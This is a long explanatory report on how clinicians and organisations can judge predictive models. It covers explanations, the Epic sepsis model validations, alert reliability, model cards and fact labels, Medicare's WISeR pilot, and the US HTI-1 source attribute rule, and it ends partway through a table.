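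There are exceptions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations written by a language model raised agreement with correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, though participants still missed more than half of the errors. In a 2026 study of skin disease, described in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, members of the public trusted written explanations whether they were right or wrong, but incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians.

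These exceptions may all be cases where people could check the explanation. Everything needed to answer a law school question is on the page, so a reader can follow the reasoning and find a bad step. A clinician can compare a description of a mole with the mole itself. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays, adds some support. Written explanations alone led participants to rely on the system too much, but written explanations combined with heatmaps worked best, perhaps because the heatmaps showed them where on the X-ray to check what the explanation said.

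Predictions of future events are harder to check. A screen might correctly show that a defendant's score is high because he missed two hearings. The judge can confirm that he missed them, but she still won't know whether he will miss the next one. Such an explanation mainly helps her find a wrong input or avoid counting a fact twice.

### Readable models or tested ones

If explanations added afterwards are unreliable, organisations need another reason to trust a model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models simple enough for people to read. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in medicine, and her colleagues put more weight on thorough testing. Although they disagree about the solution, both sides distrust explanations added to a complicated model.

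One argument for readable models is that SHAP, LIME and similar methods only approximate the model they explain. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* warns that such explanations can be unstable and can change with the method. A set of published points needs no such approximation, because the points are the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also cite several studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones.

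The case for testing is that a professional mainly needs to know whether a system works. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they act, because trials have shown that patients benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports the argument that common explanation methods may fail to make individual decisions transparent or to reveal bias, and should not replace rigorous validation. Readable models need testing too. Anyone can read the PSA's points, but a county that has just adopted it doesn't yet know how often people with a score of 1 will come back to court.

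The pneumonia project is the best argument for readable models, since researchers found the problem with asthma by reading a rule, without running more tests. Reading the rule first is much safer than relying on a test that follows patients after doctors have begun to use the predictions. Such a test could also have found the problem, but it might have done so only after doctors had sent some asthmatic patients home.

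Reading a model's rules also has limits. A reader who knew less than the doctors might have let the asthma rule pass, and in the apartment experiments, people who could see the weights overlooked a third bathroom. Supporters of readable models can fairly argue that the best readers are developers and auditors with time to study the rule. That is a good reason to prefer such models, but a busy professional may still miss their errors.

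Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts genetic variants with an ordered list of readable rules. The first rule that a variant satisfies determines how it is sorted, and a geneticist can see which rule that was. In the paper's example, the rules reduce about 5.6 million variants to 55 that might cause disease. Before applying the rules, the software checks that each one uses a suitable kind of evidence. For instance, it would reject a rule that used information about a whole gene where it needed information about a single variant. The software is a proof of concept, and the researchers have not tested it in live clinical use.

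An organisation has little reason to choose a complicated model when a readable one performs about as well. The choice is harder when the readable model performs worse. The pneumonia researchers accepted worse predictions to reduce the chance of an error that nobody could see. Like setting a threshold, making that choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the doctors who use the model should know who decided.

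## Evidence of performance, in general and on site

A hospital has to decide which of a model's test results its staff need. Reports on predictive models often lead with the AUC, which describes how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds. But a nurse who receives an alert works with only one threshold, so she needs to know how often alerts at that threshold are right and how many patients with the condition never trigger one. She also needs to know what risk a score represents, whether the figures hold for patients like hers, and how many alerts to expect in a shift.

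Professionals cannot answer any of these questions from the AUC. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, therefore calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds clinicians will use. Sendak and colleagues point out that the AUC also does not reflect how common the outcome is, so it can stay the same while alerts become much less reliable.

### When the outcome is rarer

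The invented system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the outcome's frequency falls from 5% to 1%, the share of flags that are correct falls from about 30% to about 7.5%. Staff would have to check three or four flagged patients to find one case at a hospital with the higher rate, and 13 at a hospital with the lower rate.

A developer could honestly report a system's results from one hospital and still mislead another. The second hospital could adjust the results for its own rate of the outcome, but only if sensitivity and specificity were the same there. They often differ, because patients with and without the outcome may be harder to tell apart at the second hospital, and its staff may record information differently.

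### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and that 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

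Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it independently. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. Their hospital had chosen to alert at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, their published figures give these counts:

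| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospital stays but only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time in most of the sepsis cases it flagged. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

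Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's defence, since doctors might otherwise have missed them. Finding them could save lives, but only if staff still take an alert seriously after dozens of false ones.

The company also objected to the threshold of 6, saying that it would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. Hospitals do need to choose thresholds that suit the people who will respond. But a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6, and changing the threshold can't raise the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

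Epic said that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula and that customers could find accuracy figures on its website. This information is more useful to a hospital's analysts than to a nurse on the ward. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* also describes a study that Epic cited from Prisma Health in South Carolina. Among 11,500 patients, use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Deaths are a more important measure than AUC, but an association like this isn't enough to establish that the model caused the reduction.

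The two sides had also measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model's measured accuracy also depended on when the predictions were made. Kamran and colleagues found it no better than chance before doctors had ordered tests or treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that, on the same 77,000 adults, it looked accurate when the researchers counted later predictions.

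Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, probably because sepsis was harder to recognise in sicker patients. Had sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a higher rate of sepsis would have made alerts more reliable. In Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues' *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), the model caught 14.7% of cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, cite AUCs for the first model from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

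### The revised model at four health systems

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. The new version came out in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients.

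Epic reports an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests of its sepsis model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems that had each tuned it first. To compare results fairly across the four, they set the threshold at each to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

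| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began before a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUC, but its flags were less likely to be right than those in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's flags would have been right. A nurse who moved from Oregon to MetroHealth should therefore trust each alert less, even though the model ranks patients better there.

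She would also need to learn what the scores mean in her new hospital. A score of 20 is above the threshold in Michigan and well below it at the other three. The scores run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities, so a 20 doesn't mean a 20% risk anywhere. For a score to guide a decision, the hospital has to tell staff how often patients with that score turn out to have sepsis.

The table's last row changes the meaning of "catches 60% of cases". During the first hour, the model can't give a reliable score until a blood count comes back. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition before then, and the researchers left them out. The model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. A doctor who didn't know this might be reassured when there is no early alert.

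The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems. It also corrected the old version's most serious fault by keeping most of its accuracy (AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

The study can't show whether the model finds patients whom doctors would miss altogether. Its definition of sepsis required an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would have counted as false. The researchers also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

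By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of the Epic sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. A professional who reads encouraging results for the model should therefore first find out which version her hospital has.

### Counting patients and counting alerts

Most of these figures count each patient once, but a nurse has to deal with every alert. Tuttle and colleagues compared counting by patient with counting by alert at three hospitals near Boston, where the new version ran silently for 11 weeks in 2024. The hospitals had not tuned it. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 stays.

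For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers first used the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay. With this method, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alarms for each correct alert.

Clinicians can't choose scores this way, because they would have to know in advance who will develop sepsis and when. The method also leaves out false alarms that occur days before a patient becomes septic. The researchers therefore went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the past two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

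The study is a preprint from one health system, and tuning might have improved the results. Wong, Currey and colleagues got better AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they assessed each prediction over the next 12 hours, but their alerts were hardly more reliable. Staff would need to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. A nurse who got four alerts in each 12-hour shift would see about one correct alert every five to nine shifts. If the hospital told her this at the start, she would know that a week of false alarms didn't mean the model had broken.

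Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, although it doesn't make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital should therefore test a model with the muting rules it plans to use.

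Results for the whole hospital can also hide large differences between groups of patients. In the patient-level results from Boston, the model behaved very differently at different ages:

| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Sepsis cases missed | 65% | 33% |
| Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | 0.8% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 23% | 14% |

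An alert for a 25-year-old is rare and deserves more attention than an alert for an 80-year-old. But a young patient without an alert may still be in danger, since the model missed nearly two-thirds of the sepsis cases in that group. Both patterns result from using a single threshold for all adults. The four-system study found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis. That helps in judging whether a model treats groups fairly, but a nurse still needs the figures for her patient's age group.

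### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Even Epic recommends testing its sepsis model locally. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, the director praises MetroHealth for checking the model before trying it in live care. Yet health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study of American hospitals by Nong and colleagues.

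A hospital can run a model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, and compare its scores with what happens to patients. Checking for bias this way is harder than checking accuracy, because each group of patients contains fewer cases than the whole. The Boston study covered almost 32,000 stays but included only 54 cases of sepsis among patients under 34, a number that a small hospital might take years to reach.

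Even a simple estimate needs a fair number of cases. If 10 of the first 50 flagged patients have sepsis, the positive predictive value is 20%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 11% and 33%. Small hospitals could pool results with similar hospitals, but they would have to choose their partners carefully, given the differences between the four health systems.

Testing also takes skilled staff. According to an editorial quoted by Fierce Healthcare when the Michigan study appeared, health systems should pay data scientists to evaluate models, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines. Hospitals that can't afford staff to check the developer's figures probably depend most on those figures.

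### Saying where a model fails

A professional can't memorise a table of results for every kind of patient. Someone who has studied the results can give her a few plain descriptions of where the model fails. For the new Epic version, the two 2026 studies support at least these:

- During the first hour, a patient without a blood count has no reliable score, so the lack of an alert means nothing.
- The model is probably better at spotting sepsis in patients who arrive with it than sepsis that begins later in the hospital.
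- Without local tuning, expect many false alarms in patients over 69 and many missed cases in patients under 34.

A nurse can learn from each description when to be careful and, where possible, which kind of error to expect, but she can learn neither from "performance may vary." A precise description is also harder to misuse than a general complaint that the algorithm lacks context. For example, a nurse can't use a warning about missing blood counts to dismiss an alert on a patient's third day.

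A specific warning helped people in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. But the warning appeared beside the case it concerned, so a page that nurses read once during training might help less.

### When the model changes

The four health systems replaced the first Epic model with the second and changed nothing else about how staff handled alerts, so a nurse could have kept seeing what looked like the same alert after its meaning had changed. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the old model's flags were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new model's. Nurses who had learned to dismiss the old alerts had good reason to reconsider, but they needed someone to tell them about the change.

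Sendak and colleagues want each description of a model to include a version number and a record of changes that every user can read. They also want a new description whenever a model moves to a new setting. A notice to staff could be short: "We will start using a new sepsis model on Monday. About one in five patients it flags has sepsis, compared with one in ten for the old model. The new scores can't be compared with the old ones."

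Staff need a similar notice when the hospital moves the threshold or the developer changes the target. After Epic switched to Sepsis-3, the model was meant to identify a somewhat different group of patients, even though the alert still said "sepsis". The hospital can only pass on what it knows, so Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) advises hospitals to require the developer to supply this information in the purchase contract, and again with every update.

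### Reversals in Medicare's pilot

Organisations can also learn about a system by counting how often the people who check its work change its answer. WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a pilot in Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to request advance approval for 13 services if they want to be sure Medicare will pay. Private companies use AI to assess the requests. CMS, the agency in charge, says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*.

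The most quoted figures come from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which cites Washington Post Intelligence. So of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those (58%) were approved later. Nonalgorithmic concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the machine did not approve.

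"Reversed" may be the wrong word. Cohere Health (2026), the company that handles the Texas requests, says its AI never denies a request and passes any it doesn't approve to a physician. If so, the software had left those requests undecided, and the physicians who approved them weren't overruling it. Some doctors may also have sent in missing documents between the two stages.

AASM, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cited the Texas figures from the Washington Post in the complaint that began its lawsuit against CMS. Nonalgorithmic instead credits the figures to records that EFF obtained through the lawsuit. EFF's account of the first release of records, about 1,000 pages, gives figures for denials but not for reversals. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them,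 Virtix, denied more than it approved. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the records, by then about 1,800 pages, show that CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems.

A true reversal rate would show that review is more than a formality, since reviewers sometimes change the result, but not how often the software is wrong. If clinicians review 1,000 refusals proposed by a system and reverse 50, the system may be right about nearly all of them, or the clinicians may be accepting whatever it proposes. A high rate is just as hard to interpret, because the software may be poor, the reviewers may be lenient, or the cases may be difficult ones that the software was right to refer to them.

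Who employs the reviewers also matters, because a company's own clinicians may have a reason to let a denial stand. According to EFF, Medicare pays WISeR companies for requests they deny, unless an appeal reverses the denial, and low quality scores reduce their payments by only 5% to 10%.

To learn whether the system or the reviewer was right, an organisation can ask other clinicians to judge a sample of cases without seeing either answer. It should also record how long each review takes, as Nonalgorithmic suggests, because a clinician who accepts a refusal after ten seconds has probably not read the file.

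The sample has to include cases that the system approved or never flagged. If physicians see only the requests that software does not approve, they can't discover the ones it approved wrongly. Similarly, a hospital that studied only overridden sepsis alerts in the Michigan study could have learned about the 6,128 false alarms, but not about the 1,709 patients with sepsis who never triggered an alert.

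## Model cards and fact labels: contents and completeness

Once a hospital knows how well a model works, someone has to write it down where staff will find it. Several groups have designed standard documents for describing models, but for different readers, so a nurse can easily end up with one meant for software developers.

### Four formats and their readers

Machine-learning researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The card is a short record of a model's purpose, performance and limits, which developers release with the model. Developers could use the cards to compare models, organisations could use them to decide what to adopt, and people affected by a model could use them to seek remedies. The paper's list of expected readers doesn't include professionals who have to act on a prediction.

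A model card is meant to report results by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain why combinations matter with a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976. The women the company hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for factory work were all men. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women. Similarly, a model's results can look acceptable for women and for Black patients even when it performs badly for Black women.

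Sendak and colleagues point out that people often use a model without consulting the research behind it, so they want their Model Facts label for clinicians to come with the tool. TRIPOD-AI (also written TRIPOD+AI), the checklist for journal articles, covers the research itself.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024) drafted an "applied model card" that organisations can use when buying software or keeping track of what they already have. The card describes a product in a particular use, and either the seller or a hospital that built its own tool can fill it in. CHAI's working group included people from hospitals and from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

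### Duke's sepsis label, field by field

The first Model Facts label described a sepsis model that Duke University's health system had built for itself. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the emergency department used it. The software scored every adult each hour. A nurse watched the scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient, and the doctor decided whether to treat for sepsis.

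The table follows the order of their sheet for version 1.0, except that the "mechanism" row uses the paper's description of the model.

| Field | Entry for Duke's model | What a reader might still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Deep Sepsis, 1.0 | Is this the version on my screen? |
| Summary | Estimates the probability that a patient will meet sepsis criteria within four hours | Which of the several definitions of sepsis? |
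| Mechanism | Hourly scores from medical history, vital signs and laboratory results | What happens if a result is missing? |
| Validation and performance | AUC of 0.882 on held-out records from 2014–15 and 0.943 on emergency visits in 2018; live test still to come | How many alerts are right? |
| Uses and directions | Picks out patients for further assessment; test on local data first | What should I do for a flagged patient? |
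| Warnings | Not for intensive care without further evaluation; trained on the first episode of sepsis in a stay; gives no reasons for high scores; not for diagnosis | How much worse is it in a second episode? |
| Discontinue use if | Staff raise concerns about how people use it, or performance deteriorates | How much deterioration, and who decides? |
| Other information | Publications and related models | Has anyone tested it elsewhere? |

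The warnings are the most useful part of a model card or fact label. A doctor who reads that a model was not trained or tested on intensive-care patients knows to distrust its predictions for them.

The performance entries are less useful because they omit the figures a doctor needs, which are in the paper. The tablet showed patients in red when their score was above 60%, and at that threshold the positive predictive value was 20%. This is hard to reconcile with the sheet's description of the score as a probability, because if the scores were well calibrated, at least 60% of the patients in red would go on to meet the criteria. Unless the two figures count different things, a doctor who took "above 60%" literally would overestimate the risk at least threefold. One sentence on the label could prevent this: "About one in five patients shown in red has sepsis."

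The label also has to reach the right person. Duke's emergency doctors never saw the tablet and only heard from the nurse by phone, and awareness of the system was poor during the first few weeks. The team presented it at staff meetings and trained the nurses one to one, which probably did more than the label alone could have.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's revised template, *Model Facts* (2025), fills some of the gaps. It has entries for how common the outcome is, what share of alerts are right when the model catches 60% of cases, and how the model performed in local tests on past, recent and live data. It also has a row for tests elsewhere. Duke could now fill in that row for its sepsis model, because *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model in the emergency departments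 of another health system.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation added fields to its template to meet a federal rule on health software, according to its *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. The template now has about 50 entries besides the performance table. A developer who completed them all would struggle to fit them on the single page that Sendak and colleagues wanted for busy clinicians.

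### What each format leaves out

A professional needs a model card or fact label to state at least the population, the target, the inputs, the threshold, local performance, warnings, and a rule for when to stop using the model.

| | Model card | Model Facts, 2025 | TRIPOD-AI | CHAI's draft card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Groups tested; details of training data only if possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
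| Target | No separate field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs | Yes, under model details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Yes, with the reason for it | **No** | Yes, if the study uses one | **No** |
| Local performance | **No** | Yes | Only for the study's own sites | Optional |
| Warnings | Unsuitable uses and caveats | Yes | Limitations | Yes |
| When to stop use | **No** | Yes | **No** | **No** |

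The two formats designed for health organisations and their staff don't include the threshold. Model Facts includes performance at a sensitivity of 60%, but a nurse can't tell from this which score triggers her alert. At the four health systems that tested Epic's revised sepsis model, the score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital may also have chosen a threshold at which the model catches far more or far fewer than 60% of cases.

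CHAI's card accepts a local test as one of several kinds of test, so a seller can complete the card with results from other hospitals. For sepsis models, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* suggests comparing how often the outcome occurs with and without the model. That comparison comes closer than an AUC to showing whether patients benefit, but a seller can't make it for a hospital that hasn't started using the model.

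Only Model Facts includes an entry on when to stop using the model. CHAI's card has a field for how often the developer checks and updates the product, but none for which result would be bad enough to switch it off. A useful entry would give a number and a contact, such as "Call the sepsis committee if fewer than one in ten flagged patients has sepsis over a month." Duke's own entry mentions deteriorating performance but gives no threshold, so staff could disagree about whether performance had deteriorated enough to stop.

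### Twelve documents from one company

A documentation format is useful only if developers fill it in. Lu, Callahan and colleagues tested whether they do in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers 12 widely used models from Epic, including its first sepsis model. They collected 15 guidelines, among them model cards, Model Facts and an earlier version of TRIPOD, and merged the information requested into 220 distinct items. Twelve of these items appeared in at least ten guidelines, while 77 appeared in only one.

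Four reviewers checked the "model briefs" that Epic was giving its customers in March 2021. The median brief reported 39% of the items that applied to it, and the most complete reported 47%.

| Item | Briefs that reported it |
|---|---|
| Outcome, intended use, AUC, test on the developer's own data | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% |
| How the developer handled missing data | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 42% |
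| Test on outside data | 33% |
| Performance by subgroup | 33% |
| Amount of missing data | 8% |
| Specificity | 8% |
| Uncertainty in the performance figures | 0% |
| Calibration plot | 0% |

The 39% figure understates how complete the briefs are, because the 220 items include 28 different performance measures and nobody needs them all. Without those measures, the median rises to 43%. The briefs reported an average of 74% of the items requested by Model Facts, the guideline written for clinicians, compared with 52% of those requested by model cards.

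The briefs still have serious gaps for someone who has to act on a prediction. All 12 gave the AUC, which tells that person little about an alert, but only five gave the sensitivity and only one the specificity. At most one warned users when to stop using the model. A third described a test on outside data, so most buyers had only the developer's results on its own data.

The 2022 audit by Lu and colleagues covers a single company. The reviewers agreed on only 76% of their judgements, partly because it is hard to say how much detail counts as reporting an item. After seeing an early version of the paper, Epic added confidence intervals and an explanation of how it handles missing data. The percentages therefore describe the documents from 2021 and may understate how complete later ones are.

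Developers also had few good examples to copy. Only five of the guidelines included a fully completed example for one model, and only one of those models, Duke's sepsis model, was in use at a health system.

### Readers want layers

Even a complete document may not give readers the information they need. Mingels showed three formats to Dutch clinicians and AI experts. None was enough alone, and participants had different complaints about each. They found Model Facts practical but wanted it to include the size of the training data, the balance of patient groups and the exclusions. Duke's 2025 template now covers exclusions but still has no field for the number of patients.

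The TRIPOD-AI example contained more of this background, and participants liked that it looked like a journal article. But some clinicians said they might as well read the whole article, and experts thought it left out important details because of word limits. One clinician would have used TRIPOD-AI for the background and Model Facts for daily work.

Readers also did not understand the performance table in Model Facts, according to a study by Frey and colleagues that Mingels cites. A table comparing local, recent and outside tests helps a hospital's analysts, but a nurse may learn more from one sentence stating how many alerts are correct.

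The complaint about vague warnings may not be a fair criticism of the formats. A member of Mingels's team completed all three examples from what was available about a model in a public repository, and someone who hasn't built or used a model will struggle to say where it fails. Duke's developers filled in the same kind of box with precise warnings about intensive care and repeated episodes of sepsis.

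Participants wanted a short summary with optional details. Mingels compares this to Wikipedia, where a reader can stop after the introduction or go on to the sections and sources. For Duke's sepsis model, the summary could be two sentences beside the score: "About one in five patients shown in red has sepsis. This model has not been tested in intensive care." Readers who want more detail could go on to the one-page label and then to a full report.

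The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Mortality Model Information/Evaluation* shows what a third layer can offer. The training data came from 288,116 adult stays at three hospitals between 2015 and 2018, and 6,211 of those patients died in hospital. Patients who came from nursing facilities accounted for 1.5% of stays but 8.3% of deaths. A doctor at Duke Raleigh can also see that about 15% of the stays were at her hospital. She is unlikely to look this up while treating someone, but she might want it before deciding how much to rely on the model.

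The first layer matters most because many people will never open the others. If a hospital puts the praise in the summary and the warnings behind a link, many readers will probably miss the warnings.

### Sliders and cards that software can read

Mitchell and colleagues suggested that digital model cards include a slider that lets readers change the threshold and see how the performance figures change. This would help a hospital committee that has to choose a threshold. A nurse can't change the threshold, so she mainly needs the figures for the one in use. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test the slider, and they left the study of how different readers use model information to future work.

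Other designers want software to read the cards. *AI Transparency on FHIR* (2025), from HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, includes a very early draft of a model card for record systems. The card has fields for an identifier, a name, a description, the type of model, and links to the parts of a patient's record where someone used the model.

With those links, a hospital that discovered a model had been using faulty inputs could look up every patient affected. British family doctors had to track down affected patients after the error in their heart-risk calculator.

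The rest of the draft is much less detailed. All of its fields are optional, and it has none for the population, the threshold or the warnings. A developer would have to put these in the free-text description, where software can't use them reliably. With a separate field for the age range, the record system could compare each patient's age with the limits and warn the doctor only when the patient was outside them. That might ease the clinicians' worry about pop-ups, since most patients wouldn't trigger one.

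### Can a seller's own claims be trusted?

Critics can fairly call these documents advertising, because the seller often writes them. An example in CHAI's draft supports this complaint. The company Aidoc, which had a member in CHAI's working group, completed a card for software that flags suspected brain bleeds on CT scans so that radiologists can read those scans sooner. Under "known biases or ethical considerations", Aidoc entered "None". Further down, the card lists the race of the test patients as unavailable, so the company could not have checked whether the software worked equally well across racial groups.

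CHAI says that the example was still under review and is not an endorsement, and that the card does not replace independent evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues write that the accuracy of a card in their format depends on the integrity of its creator, and they doubt that standards will prevent misleading cards any time soon.

Once a company has put a claim in writing, other people can check it. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported that Epic's first sepsis model did much worse than its information sheet indicated. They could make that comparison only because Epic had published a figure. But a high completion rate doesn't mean the contents are right, because Lu and colleagues credited every brief in their audit for reporting an AUC, whether or not hospitals could reproduce it.

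Readers can check precise claims even without new data. Aidoc reports a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83% on 220 scans. Those percentages are possible only if 104 scans showed a bleed and 116 didn't. Nearly half of the test scans showed a bleed, and about 94% of the flags were correct. If only 5% of a hospital's scans showed a bleed, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about half of its flags correct. The card doesn't give this figure, but a buyer can calculate it from the reported results, which isn't possible when a card's entry is "None".

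Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. Mitchell and colleagues' paper includes a card for software that detects abusive comments. The card shows that the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that the fifth did better. Some users had already found the problem, though, so the card only confirmed a known fault.

The reply is convincing for specific claims that someone has the data and time to test. Even then, the check can come late. The Michigan study appeared three years after Epic released its model, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Without waiting for such a study, a hospital considering a model can send back a card that lists no known biases and ask which groups the company tested and how many patients were in each.

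## The United States rule on source attributes and its repeal

United States law has required documents like these for some predictive systems since January 2025. Developers who supply a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with their electronic record software must give customers access to a description of it covering 31 items, called source attributes. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

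The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the federal certification programme for record software. ONC created the source attribute requirement in a rule called HTI-1 and removed it in a later rule, HTI-5. Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023) reports that ONC issued HTI-1 on 13 December 2023.

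### What developers had to disclose

Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that health-care providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system, according to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A condition of certification therefore affects nearly every American hospital.

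HTI-1 covered tools that had learned from training data and produced a prediction, classification, recommendation or similar output. These ranged from short formulas with fitted weights to neural networks. But developers had to provide source attributes only for tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) points out. If a hospital had one readmission score that came with its certified record system and bought another from a start-up, it could see the source attributes of the first, but the rule did not require the start-up to provide any for the second.

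The regulation sorts the attributes into nine groups.

| Group | Attributes | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, whether they resemble the intended patients, and whether inputs include facts such as race or sex |
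| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| Outside testing | 4 | Where the test took place, who ran it, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's own data and on outside data, and any studies of effects on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer checks validity and fairness over time, and results on local data |
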